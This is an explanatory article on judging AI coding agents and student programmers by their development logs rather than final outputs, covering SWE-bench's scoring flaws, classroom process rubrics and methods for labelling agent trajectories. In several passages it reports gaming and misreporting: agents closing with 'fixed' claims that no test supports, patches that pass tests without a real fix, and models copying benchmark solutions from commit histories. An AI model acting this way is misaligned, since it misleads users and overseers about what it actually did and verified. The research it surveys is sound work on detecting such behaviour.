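# Evaluating AI-built models and code by their development traces

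## What is a development trace, and what does the final output leave out?

A development trace is the chronological record of how a program or model was built, including abandoned attempts. AI systems that write software produce these records almost as a by-product, because each command they issue and each reply they get passes through other software that can log it. Most evaluation looks only at the finished product.

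*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical AI agents that fix the same software fault. The first looks at a few relevant files, finds the cause, makes a small change and tests it. The second makes an edit, sees a check fail, tries a very similar edit that also fails, and repeats this until something works. The usual benchmark labels both runs "resolved". Runs like the second do occur. The paper classes 10.7% of the passing runs it studied as weak in process.

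The artefact is the finished product, which here is a code change but could also be a whole program, a trained model or a research report. Both agents are coding agents, meaning language models that read, edit and run code through tools over many steps. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that turns its text into actions, gives it tools, feeds it results and decides when a run ends. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) defines an agent by four components: the model, the prompt that frames its role, the set of tools, and one special tool that ends the run. Changing any of the other three produces a different agent with the same model, so a leaderboard that lists only the model's name doesn't fully identify the agent.

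Outcome evaluation means assessing only the finished artefact, for example by checking whether it passes a set of tests. Process evaluation means using the development trace to assess how the artefact was made. An engineer who reads the finished code line by line and grades its design is still doing outcome evaluation.

### What a trajectory contains

The trace of one run of one agent is a trajectory. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write it as

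τ = ⟨u₀, (m₁, c₁, o₁), …, (mₖ, cₖ, oₖ), m_final⟩

where u₀ is the user's request. Then come k rounds, each with a message mᵢ from the agent, a tool call cᵢ (a search, a file read, an edit, a test command) and an observation oᵢ, which is whatever the tool sent back. The closing message m_final summarises the work and the checks.

| Part | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Request, u₀ | The task and the limits the user set | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
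| Messages, mᵢ | Plans, assumptions, stated reasons | Whether an assumption holds, or whether the stated reason drove the action |
| Tool calls, cᵢ | Which files the agent read or changed, which tests it started | Why it chose them, or how they turned out |
| Observations, oᵢ | Errors, test output, the code the agent retrieved | Anything the agent never opened or ran |
| Closing message, m_final | What the agent claims to have done and checked | Whether the claim is true |

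The order of events matters too. A test that fails and then passes after an edit is decent evidence of a repair, but if the edit comes after both test runs, the change is untested.

An agent's messages are the part of a trace that is easiest to read and to trust too much. Luo and colleagues follow an agent that had to add a mode to cattrs, a Python library that turns raw data such as dictionaries into typed objects. The new mode would keep a record's valid fields when other fields failed to convert. Developers who use cattrs can register a "hook", a function of their own that the library should call whenever it builds an object of a certain type. Partway through, the agent wrote that it would build the mode as a separate path that still used the registered hooks. A second agent, reviewing the code with access to the trajectory, tested this assumption by registering a hook that always returns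 an object holding 999 and then feeding in the value "1". The old path gave 999, but the new path gave 1 because it had skipped the hook.

Running the code proved the agent's assumption false, but the agent's message was still useful because it gave the reviewer something specific to check.

Zhuo and Liu use a slightly different notation:

ξ = ⟨(x₀, a₀, o₁), (x₁, a₁, o₂), …, xₙ⟩, with n ≤ N

Here xₜ is the whole history of the run up to turn t, aₜ is the tool call the agent picks, and N is a cap on the number of turns. The agent picks each action based on that whole history, so one misread file early on can affect everything that follows. The run ends when the agent calls its stop tool or reaches the cap. An agent that judged its work complete may leave the same patch as one that ran out of turns.

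A trace records behaviour but not the network's internal activations, which interpretability research studies. Zhuo and Liu therefore treat trajectories as evidence of observable choices and do not claim access to hidden intent.

### Other kinds of trace

Some systems generate many candidate programs, score each one automatically and derive new candidates from the better ones. A search trace records the candidates, their scores and which candidates each was derived from. Unlike a trajectory, which is linear, a search trace branches, and most of its branches end in programs the search discarded.

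An experiment log records each version of a statistical model that a person or an agent tries, including the settings, the version of the data and the resulting score. Much of its value is in showing how many attempts were made. Suppose one model scores 91% on its builder's first attempt, and another scores 91% as the best of two hundred attempts. The second score deserves more suspicion because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck, but the model file doesn't show how many attempts there were.

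Another kind of trace is the record of a training run, which includes the order of the data, the settings (including the random seed), and the checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training. A trained network probably needs a record more than any other artefact, because it consists of a huge set of numbers that nobody can read as a reviewer reads a patch. Training adjusts those numbers a batch at a time, so the order of the data can change the result. Checkpoints let an investigator replay the run, which means restarting it from a saved point, with one thing changed if necessary.

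One project can produce several of these records. If an agent is building a forecasting model, some tool calls in its trajectory will start training runs, each with its own record, and the scores will go into an experiment log. A project's commit history (the sequence of versions its developers chose to save) is also a development trace, but a less detailed one, because it omits the failed test runs between versions.

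### How SWE-bench scores a fix

The label "resolved" in the opening example comes from SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 open-source Python projects. They kept those that the projects had accepted and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

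For each task the agent gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, which on average means 438,000 lines of code. It does not see the tests. It hands in a patch, a file that lists the lines to change, and the grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The pass-to-pass tests already pass and should go on passing. Call the two groups F and P:

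score = 1 if the patch applies and every test in F and P passes; otherwise 0

The benchmark result is the percentage of tasks that score 1. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that this protocol counts a partial fix the same as a patch that breaks something else, or as no valid patch.

There are good reasons to score this way. It takes few resources, can be repeated, and leaves the agent free to find a solution the original developers never thought of. But a score of 1 still leaves much unknown.

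The final output doesn't establish whether a patch is correct. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed in their own fix, so a patch can pass and still be wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the available test files on passing patches from three tools of the time, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They also had a language model write new tests to distinguish each passing patch from the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Different behavior doesn't necessarily make a patch wrong. They checked a sample of 77 such patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly incorrect. Overall, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong.

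One case comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) raised an error about imaginary coordinates, because the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returned something Python treats as true even when that part was zero. The human fix checks whether the imaginary part differs from zero. The tool's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. The error goes away and the benchmark's tests pass, but SymPy now accepts points with imaginary coordinates in that mode.

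Passing the tests also doesn't show that a project's maintainers would accept the code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each one. METR found that roughly half of the test-passing patches would not be merged, after correcting for the maintainers' inconsistency. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had already merged. They rejected some AI patches over style and project conventions, and others because the patches did not solve the issue or broke other code. The agents ran on models from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat the gap between passing and merging as a fixed limit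 on ability.

The tests themselves may also be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500. OpenAI chose those 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the harder successor, are broken. It bases this estimate on an agent-assisted review, which found 27.4% broken, and a review by human engineers, which found 34.1%.

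These faults can make a correct fix fail or an incomplete one pass. In one Verified task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The tests for some Pro tasks check so little that half a fix passes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on Verified and no longer recommends Pro.

Most of these problems could be fixed without a development trace. Better tests would catch the SymPy patch, and a maintainer can see bad style in the code. But testing the patch can't show what the agent tried and abandoned, or whether it worked out the answer at all.

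### Three uses of a trace

People may read a trace to judge the artefact, the system that made it, or whether its score was reported honestly. The same trace can support a different verdict on each.

When evaluating the artefact, a trace is mainly useful for finding where to look for problems, as in the cattrs case. Luo and colleagues find that reviewing agents with access to trajectories catch somewhat more problems on average. Sahoo and colleagues warn that a run with a high process score may still end in an incorrect or insecure patch, so reviewers have to test the code and judge it directly, even when the trace is orderly.

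Judging the system means asking what the agent will do next time, so the difference between the two agents in the opening example matters a great deal, even if their patches are identical. Repeated guessing works when tests are quick and mistakes do no harm. Sahoo and colleagues argue that it becomes a risk in large projects, where tests are expensive or the agent cannot undo an action. They add that developers who collect runs to train new models commonly keep whatever passed, so they keep the guesser's run along with the careful one. However, a single trajectory is weak evidence about a system, since the same agent may approach the task differently on another run.

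Even a good patch can earn a misleading score, because the agent may have already known the answer. OpenAI first noticed signs of this when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has hidden tests that require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its recorded reasoning, the model mentioned this parameter and guessed which Django release had introduced it. A Django user would have no reason to object to the resulting code, but the pass is very weak evidence that the model can solve problems it has not seen before, and the patch alone would not have revealed why.

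SWE-bench Pro had a cruder version of the problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. An agent has to make a tool call to read a commit history, so a full trajectory should show this copying. But a model can recall a fix from training data without a tool call, and if it never mentions doing so in a message, the trajectory may look just like one in which the agent solved the problem itself.

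## How is the building process scored when the builder is a student?

Teachers had trouble judging students' understanding from their finished programs long before coding agents existed. A working program may come from understanding, repeated guessing or copying a neighbour, and a failing program may be one block short of working.

Metcalf, Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Computational Thinking through the Lenses of Functionality and Computational Fluency*, scored programs by eight- and nine-year-olds. Working mostly in pairs, the children snapped together blocks of code to make a simulated beaver build a dam, and the software saved a copy of the program each time a pair changed and ran it. The researchers first scored how well each program took the beaver through the steps of building the dam. These scores tracked progress on the task, but they didn't match the researchers' own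 judgement, as educators, of what pairs with half-working programs had understood. So they wrote a second rubric to score how well a pair used sequences, loops and conditionals. With it, they found growing fluency in the 47 pairs' work, which the first scores had missed.

Saved programs still omit most of what pupils do between runs. To study this, researchers long relied on questionnaires, interviews and asking pupils to think aloud. In *Measuring and Analyzing Students' Strategic Learning Behaviors in Open-Ended Learning Environments*, Zhang, Biswas and Hutchins (2021) fault these methods because pupils report how they believe they work, and interviewers interpret the answers through their own assumptions. Educational software can now log each action with its time, so researchers can look at what pupils did.

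### Deciding in advance what counts as evidence

A raw log has the opposite fault, because it holds thousands of clicks and no marks. Evidence-centred design, an approach that Robert Mislevy and colleagues set out in 2003, makes the designer work out the link between clicks and marks before any pupil sits the task. Here it is in outline, for the skill of running a fair experiment:

1. State the skill. The pupil should be able to change one variable while holding the others constant, which science teachers call control of variables.
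2. Say which actions would show it. Two experiments that differ only in the amount of water are evidence of the skill. Two that differ in both water and light are not, because the pupil can't tell which change made the difference.
3. Design a task that calls for those actions. Pupils must be free to get it wrong. If the software locked every setting but one, every log would look skilful.
4. Write the scoring rule, for example one point for each variable that the pupil isolates.

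Designers can only reward actions they thought of. Grover, Bienkowski and colleagues (2016) therefore combined evidence-centred design with a search of the logs for patterns nobody had predicted. In *Assessing Problem-Solving Process At Scale*, they reported this as work in progress, with novices and expert programmers playing Blockly games, puzzles that players solve with blocks of code.

### Partial credit in PISA 2025

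PISA is the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, and its 2025 round includes an assessment called Learning in the Digital World. In *Evaluating Students' Scientific Inquiry Strategies in Large-Scale Digital Assessments*, Srivastava, Linsenmayer and colleagues (2025) wrote a rubric for one prototype unit, in which students investigate how light, water and soil type affect a tomato crop. The 30-minute unit starts with a short pre-test and some guided practice with a virtual tutor. The rubric applies to the open challenge that follows, which students do without the tutor.

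| What the student does in the challenge | Points |
|---|---|
| Recognises that soil type does not affect the yield | 1 |
| Picks the graph in which yield rises and then falls as light increases | 2 |
| Recognises that water affects the yield | 1 |
| Picks the graph in which yield rises in a straight line with water | 2 |
| Selects experiments that demonstrate the effect of water | 1 |
| Selects experiments that demonstrate the effect of light | 1 |
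| Runs 3–5, 6–11 or all 12 different experiments | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Controls water or light in one soil, both in one soil, or both in both soils | 1, 2 or 3 |

Six of the 14 points are for correct conclusions about tomatoes, and a marker could award these without any log. Two are for choosing good evidence, and the last six depend on the experiments themselves.

Srivastava and colleagues applied the rubric to logs from a pilot with 6,800 students in 63 countries. The average score was 3.62 out of 14. Students did better at controlling variables (2.04 out of 6) than at working out relationships from the data (1.57 out of 8), where half scored zero. An all-or-nothing mark would have put most of these students in the same group.

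The pre-test score correlated with the challenge score at 0.54, so prior knowledge mattered but left much of the variation in challenge scores unexplained. Among students in the lower half of the pre-test, 22.5% finished in the upper half on the challenge. These students spent an average of 223 seconds on the challenge, and 91% of them used the graph button. Those who stayed in the lower half spent an average of 68 seconds, and 30% used the button.

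Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that engagement affects success, though they concede that time is a crude measure of engagement. 68 seconds is hardly enough to plan and run a set of experiments, so some of the low scores may come from students who gave up, regardless of what they knew about fair tests. The researchers also say that formal validation of the rubric is still to come.

### Finding strategies in the logs of 52 pupils

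Zhang and colleagues instead looked first for sequences of actions that many pupils shared, then examined which of these were associated with learning. The 52 sixth-graders in their study spent 14 school days using CTSiM, software in which pupils learn science by building simulations. They simulated accelerating cars, collisions and dye spreading through water.

The researchers grouped the logged actions into reading, building and checking. Building covers a conceptual model, which lists the objects and properties that matter, and a computational model, which is built from executable code blocks. Students can check their work by running their simulation alone or beside an expert's, whose code they never see.

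An edit counts as effective if it brings the pupil's model closer to the expert's:

d(M_after, E) < d(M_before, E)

M is the student's model, E is the expert's, and d is the distance between them. For code, the software represents each program as a tree of blocks, and d is the tree edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other. For conceptual models, d depends on how many components the two models share.

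An algorithm then searched for sequences that at least 70% of the pupils had used, allowing one stray action between steps. In the car unit it found 11, which the researchers sorted into six strategies:

- reading several pages in a row
- reading, then building
- building, then going back to the reading
- tinkering, which means alternating edits and tests by trial and error
- switching between the conceptual model and the code
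- revising the model after a test

The most widespread sequence was a test run followed by effective edits to the code. It appeared in 94% of the logs, about five times per pupil.

Zhang and colleagues split the class by how much each pupil's test score rose from before the course to after it. The 28 high gainers and 24 low gainers divided their time in almost the same way. Editing code, for example, took up 32% of one group's time and 33% of the other's. The order of their actions differed more. In the diffusion unit, high gainers followed a model test with improvements to both the code and the conceptual model 1.14 times on average, against 0.58 for low gainers. Low gainers more often edited, compared their model with the expert's and edited again without a clear improvement, doing so 0.88 times on average, against 0.14 for high gainers.

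Zhang and colleagues claim only a correlation, and even that needs careful interpretation because their labels partly depend on the result. A test followed by effective edits counts as revising, while much the same sequence with unhelpful edits counts as tinkering. A pupil who already understands diffusion will make more effective edits under any strategy. The two groups' finished models did not differ significantly, though, so the logs did contain information that the models alone did not.

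### A short log, scored by hand

In an invented example of the coding, a pupil has to model a car that speeds up under a steady force and stops at a finish line. The expert's model has four blocks. To keep the arithmetic simple, distance here means the number of missing blocks plus the number of blocks that don't belong.

| | Action | Result | Distance | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the page on force | | 4 | Read, then build |
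| 2 | Adds "acceleration = force ÷ mass" | | 3 | Read, then build |
| 3 | Runs the model | Car stays still | 3 | Test, then revise |
| 4 | Adds "increase speed by acceleration" | | 2 | Test, then revise |
| 5 | Runs the model | Speed rises, car stays still | 2 | Tinkering |
| 6 | Adds "increase position by acceleration" | | 3 | Tinkering |
| 7 | Compares with the expert's car | Only the expert's car speeds up | 3 | Test, then revise |
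| 8 | Changes that block to "increase position by speed" | | 1 | Test, then revise |
| 9 | Runs the model | Car speeds up but passes the line | 1 | Final check |
| 10 | Hands in the model | | 1 | |

Suppose the scoring rule gives one point for reading before the first edit, one for each check that leads straight to an effective edit (up to three), and one for running the model after the last edit. The pupil gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 out of 5. Graded only on whether the car behaves like the expert's, the pupil gets 0 out of 1.

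A more detailed grade of the finished product, with one point for each correct block, would be 3 out of 4 and would not require a log. But it would not show actions 5 to 8, in which the pupil confused speed with acceleration, saw the effect and corrected it. A teacher could use that information in the next lesson.

Suppose a classmate plans the whole model on paper, enters four correct blocks and runs it once. The classmate would get a product grade of 1 out of 1 but a process score of 1 out of 5, because the log contains no reading and there was nothing to repair.

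### Sorting attempts at Bebras tasks

Both CTSiM and the example need an expert's solution for comparison. *Modelling of Computational Thinking Automated Assessment* (Masiulionytė-Dagienė, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Vilnius University, starts instead from similarities between pupils' attempts. Its data come from the Lithuanian edition of Bebras, an international computing contest that normally marks only the final answer to its interactive tasks.

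She described each attempt by features such as the time taken, the number of actions, and which objects the pupil clicked and in what order. A clustering algorithm grouped similar attempts without a preset number of groups. It produced seven classes of incorrect solutions and four of correct ones, so two pupils with the same wrong answer could fall into different classes.

She then trained a neural network to assign attempts to these classes. It reached 85.9% accuracy on incorrect solutions and 93.0% on correct ones, but it missed many examples of the rarer types, finding only 46% and 32% of the cases for two types of incorrect solution. When she gave rare classes more weight in training, those two figures rose to 84% and 73%, while overall accuracy fell to 83.4% on incorrect solutions and 90.6% on correct ones. Masiulionytė-Dagienė thinks the trade is worthwhile, since an assessment shouldn't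 ignore a strategy just because few pupils use it.

These accuracy figures measure how well the network reproduces the classes, but give little evidence of whether the classes deserve different marks. She asked educators about that, and they found the groups understandable and meaningful for assessment and feedback.

### Language models as readers of student logs

All of these methods need experts to write rules or interpret patterns for each new task. *ClickSight* (Radmehr, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a large language model could take over part of that work. The model receives a student's log, a description of the software and definitions of the strategies to look for. For each strategy, it picks out the relevant actions, explains what they suggest and assesses how far the student followed the strategy. It then combines these assessments into a written account of up to 500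 words.

The researchers ran 12 models on the logs of 365 students. 205 students had used PharmaSim, a virtual pharmacy in which trainees question a patient and choose a diagnosis, and 160 had used Beer's Law Lab, a simulation of how light passes through a coloured solution. Each verdict had to be present, agree with the label from an existing rule-based detector, rest on suitable evidence from the log and be clearly written. GPT-5 met all four conditions in 94.5% of its verdicts for PharmaSim and 73.5% for Beer's Law Lab.

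The gap probably comes from the kind of evidence involved. In PharmaSim, checking whether a trainee asked a certain question is often enough. Judging control of variables in Beer's Law Lab requires comparing actions across the whole session and counting them exactly. When given automatic counts of the relevant actions, one open model, Qwen3-80B-Thinking, produced fully satisfactory verdicts 70% of the time, up from 45%. The counts mostly improved the evidence it cited, while the share of correct verdicts hardly changed.

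Two learning-science experts independently rated a sample of 30 accounts. Their average Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was at least 0.85 on correctness and evidence. The researchers then calibrated an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, against the experts' ratings and used it to grade the rest. Its kappa with the experts was at least 0.70 on every criterion. In *ClickSight* (Radmehr, Shved and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the system, experts graded all 400 accounts, but these covered only 50 students.

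The judge's scores warrant some caution. The researchers measured its agreement on the same 30 accounts they had used to calibrate it, and GPT-5 had written all of them, so they are a weak basis for grading 11 other models. The reference labels also came from existing rules, but ClickSight would be most useful for strategies that have no such rules, where its accuracy is harder to check.

Radmehr and colleagues found that some wrong verdicts cited actions the student really had performed but left out others that were evidence against the verdict. A teacher would struggle to spot this kind of error, because checking the quotations against the log would not expose it.

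### When several routes are good

The main objection to process rubrics is that there are often several good ways to build something and a rubric may reward only one, as the classmate who planned on paper illustrates. Metcalf and colleagues show three working beaver programs that use different conditionals and nest them differently. In CTSiM, some pupils' models behaved just like the expert's but contained a harmless extra, such as a block that set a car's colour, and the distance measure counted this as an error. In a milder case, the PISA rubric gives two points for coverage to a student who works out every relationship from eight well-chosen experiments, and three to one who runs all 12.

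Partial credit softens the penalty for an unusual route. A rubric can also score concepts rather than a particular arrangement of blocks, as Metcalf and colleagues did with loops and conditionals. Zhang and colleagues let pupils act in any order, and their software rewrites some equivalent pieces of code into a standard form before comparing them. This rewriting handles small variations, but it doesn't help a pupil whose valid design differs from the expert's throughout.

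Another reply is to use process scores for feedback and grade students by other measures. Bhatt, Verbert and Van Den Noortgate (2024), in *A Method for Developing Process-Based Assessments for Computational Thinking Tasks*, grouped 29 students by how they approached a programming task. The groups had varying success on the task but did not differ on a traditional test of computational thinking. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but the result does not support treating the groups as levels of general ability. The researchers recommend using the method to give feedback on the specific task. Radmehr and colleagues likewise warn against treating a judgment about one session as evidence of a lasting trait in the student.

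The objection is weaker when the method is what the class is meant to learn. If pupils are learning to control variables, one who guesses the right graph hasn't shown that skill, so the teacher has good reason to withhold marks. This defence doesn't apply to coding agents, because it depends on the pupil being there to learn, and people don't run coding agents to teach them.

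## How are an agent's raw logs turned into behaviours and strategies?

CTSiM's designers built every button a pupil could press, so they knew what each click in the log meant. A coding agent mostly types shell commands, and many different commands can do the same thing. Each scaffold also has its own log format. Before researchers can compare agents, they have to convert the logs to one format, sort the commands into a small set of actions and summarise the sequence.

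### From log files to actions

Converting raw logs into a common format can be a large job in itself. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gathered 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks, stored as chat messages, tool-call records and other structures. They rewrote each trajectory as a series of steps, each containing one model output and whatever the tools returned. They also merged aliases so that a model listed under several names counted once. They then discarded runs that were very short, had an unidentifiable scaffold, or involved several agents or branches. After further filtering and a cap of 30 runs for each combination of model, task and scaffold, 27,803 trajectories remained.

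Logs are also difficult to analyse because one tool call can contain several commands. For example, an agent may search for a function, change it and run a test in a single line. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) splits such lines into separate actions using a parser for Bash, a common shell language.

Even then, the name of a command doesn't settle what the agent was doing. `cat` usually prints a file, but with a redirection sign it can overwrite one. `pytest` runs tests, which an agent may do to find a fault or to check a repair. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, handle this by also checking whether the command touches a test file and whether the agent has already changed the application's code. Their rules sort actions into localisation (finding the fault), patching and validation:

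| Action | Before any patch | After a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Search or read application code | Localisation | Localisation |
| Read a test file | Localisation | Validation |
| Create or edit a test file | Localisation | Validation |
| Edit application code | Patching | Patching |
| Run `python` or `pytest` | Localisation | Validation |

An agent that opens a test file before editing anything is probably learning what the code should do. If it opens one after an edit, it is more likely looking for a test to check the repair. The rules assign purpose by timing, so they can be wrong. For example, they classify rerunning a failing test after the first edit as validation, even when the agent is trying to track down a second fault.

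Rules also need updating as agents change. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 72.1% of its recognised edits by running short Python scripts from the shell. The rules in the table would classify such a script as a test run, so the parser would miss the edit. It could then misread the tests that follow because it would have no record of a patch.

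### Strings and graphs

Once every action has a label, a program can shorten a run to a string. Liu and colleagues compare two runs of the scaffold SWE-agent, with different models, on a fault in Django. Both runs produced nearly the same patch, and both passed. The string for the run with Devstral-Small is L₅P₅LPV, which stands for five localisation actions, then five patching actions, then one more of each, then a validation. The string for the run with DeepSeek-V3 is L₆P, or six localisation actions and one patching action. The DeepSeek-V3 agent considered edge cases in its reasoning but never ran a test on its patch.

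The strings are easy to compare, but they omit a lot. For example, P₅ doesn't show that two of the five patching actions in the Devstral run were failed attempts at the same edit. Liu and colleagues therefore also build a graph, called a Graphectory. Each distinct action, meaning a command with its arguments, becomes one node. One kind of edge follows the order of events, so an agent that repeats an action creates a loop. Another kind links directories to the files and blocks of code inside them, so the graph can show an agent going deep into one folder, backing out and starting again elsewhere.

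Across 3,973 runs, Jyu and colleagues report that logs averaged 35,664 lines and graphs about 35 nodes, each linked to the original text. They asked five people to find runs with certain features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. Participants got 8% of the answers right with a text viewer and 84% with the graphs. However, everyone used the text viewer first, and the questions favoured visual search.

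Liu and colleagues found that unresolved runs had larger graphs with more loops than resolved ones. But graphs were also larger for harder tasks and for stronger models, which explored more, so a large graph can come from a struggling agent or a thorough one.

### Fixed rules for suspicious patterns

A graph leaves its reader to decide which loops are a problem. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, instead wrote a catalogue of patterns that may indicate trouble. Their system, TraceProbe, translates each log into nine types of action and labels the effect of each one, such as whether an edit survived or the agent later overwrote it. An exact rule then defines each pattern:

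- A search loop is at least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or validation command between them.
- Re-read churn is three or more reads of the same file within ten actions, with no edit to that file in between.
- An unsupported completion claim is a closing message with a word such as "fixed" or "resolved" in it, when no validation command has succeeded since the last edit to the source code.

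Shu and colleagues applied the catalogue to 2,500 SWE-bench Verified trajectories from five combinations of model and scaffold. Search loops appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of resolved ones. They appeared in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% on hard ones, so task difficulty may explain at least part of the gap between failed and resolved runs. Resolved runs were more likely than failed ones to have no recognised validation command near the end (63.2% against 58.2%), although this is supposed to be a bad habit.

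The researchers then applied the same thresholds to SWE-bench Pro. Search loops were again more common in failed runs. Tool oscillation, in which an agent repeatedly reads a file and makes an edit that doesn't last, was more common in failed runs on Verified but in resolved runs on Pro.

Exact rules can still miss events in the logs. TraceProbe found a passing validation command in fewer than 5% of runs for every combination of model and scaffold. That is surprisingly low, since up to 38% of runs had a recognised validation command near the end. Agents' checks may have failed very often, but it seems more likely that the rules missed many passes. If so, some claims were wrongly labelled "unsupported".

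### Labels from language models

Rules about commands can't label a plan or a change of mind, because those appear only in the agent's messages. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces Act-ONOMY, a taxonomy of 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories, derived from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in research papers. A language model reads each turn of a trajectory, picks out phrases that indicate a behaviour and assigns each one a category. In SWE-agent's runs, this method identified planning, evaluating and reflecting, while an earlier analysis by SWE-agent's developers had covered only what the commands were for.

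On 20 unseen sentences, two of the researchers agreed on the main action with a kappa of 0.87, and the language model agreed with one of them at 0.74. Both figures are good, but the sample is tiny, and its sentences came from research papers, which are less messy than agents' own messages.

Agreement can be much lower when the question calls for more judgement. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026), four language models compared an agent's response with the human fix and classified where the two first diverged. Each model's average kappa with the others was between 0.12 and 0.16, so the choice of LLM judge could largely determine the result.

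Oderinwale's method builds units of behaviour from the logs, without a list drawn up in advance. It starts with single actions and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new unit. If agents often edit and then test, "edit, test" becomes one unit, which can later merge with its neighbours. Oderinwale stopped at 192 units, the point at which grouping runs by their units best matched the agents that had produced them. Repeating the method on the same data gives the same units, but a different set of agents could produce different ones.

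| Method | Same result if repeated? | What it covers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based parser | Yes | Commands that its rules recognise | Unusual commands, plans, reasons |
| Process graph | Yes, with the same phase rules | Order, repetition, movement through the project | Anything the parser mislabelled, and plans |
| Catalogue of detectors | Yes, except for detectors that use LLM labels | A short list of named patterns | Patterns nobody listed |
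| Learned vocabulary | Yes, on the same set of runs | Frequent sequences | Rare sequences, and what a sequence is for |
| LLM labels | Not reliably | Plans and evaluations as well as commands | Varies with the model and prompt |

A repeatable method can still be inaccurate, because a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time, but someone can find the rule, correct it and run everything again. Oderinwale's library, ProcGrep, uses this kind of exact matching to search traces, for example to find runs that edited code and submitted it untested. It scored perfectly in a comparison with six language models, but this means little because Oderinwale had used ProcGrep's own matches as the correct answers.

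Rules also take little computing power. Badertdinov and Golubev used them to parse more than 140,000 trajectories in an hour or two on one ordinary computer, whereas Zhao and colleagues, who used Act-ONOMY's categories, needed a language model to read 947,383 steps.

### The same solve rate, different workflows

Badertdinov and Golubev's corpus is the largest direct test of whether these labels provide information that a solve rate (the share of tasks solved) does not. It contains 143,209 trajectories from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that draws its tasks from recent activity in open-source projects. The trajectories come from 125 configurations built on 117 models. A configuration is a model together with its scaffold, reasoning effort (how much the model is set to reason) and other settings.

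The parser assigns each tool call one of ten main operations, such as searching, reading, changing a file or running a formal test. It also records the type of file, the type of change and how the agent read the file. It ignores the agent's written reasoning.

To check the parser, the researchers had six language models label 500 actions without seeing the parser's labels. A label became the reference when at least five models agreed on it. The parser matched the reference on 82.4% of main operations and 96.6% of ways of reading, but on only 77.0% of file roles (such as whether a file was a test) and 68.8% of types of change. It got all four right 77.5% of the time.

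No human checked these labels, and the six models may share mistakes. The sample deliberately included many rare operations, so the parser's accuracy on a typical run could be different. The audit also covered single actions and not the longer sequences that some of the study's measures depend on. There are six of these measures:

- total actions: every tool call the agent attempts, except the final submission
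- exploration share: the proportion of actions spent searching, listing or reading files
- non-test writes: changes to files other than tests, with no visible error
- test runs: how often the agent starts a recognised testing tool
- repeated failures: how often a command fails and the agent's next attempt at it fails in the same form
- unproductive tail: actions after the last non-test write or passing test, whichever came later

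Counts of non-test writes depend heavily on the parser's weaker fields, so Badertdinov and Golubev treat them as rough indicators.

They then found 60 pairs of configurations that had the same scaffold but different models, and whose solve rates over at least 50 shared tasks were within one percentage point of each other. For each measure, they calculated the difference between the two configurations on each task and resampled the tasks to get a 95% interval. If the interval excluded zero, they counted the pair as different on that measure.

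Two batches of runs from the same system also differ somewhat by chance. To measure how much, the researchers repeatedly split each system's runs in half and compared the halves in the same way.

| Measures that differ | Two halves of the same system | Pairs with matched solve rates |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least 2 of 6 | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least 3 of 6 | 0.78% | 96.7% (58 of 60) |

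Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the differences between the matched pairs. But the table doesn't show how large those differences are, because with enough runs the interval for even a small, steady difference will exclude zero. Two systems with equal solve rates could also be solving different tasks, which may call for different work.

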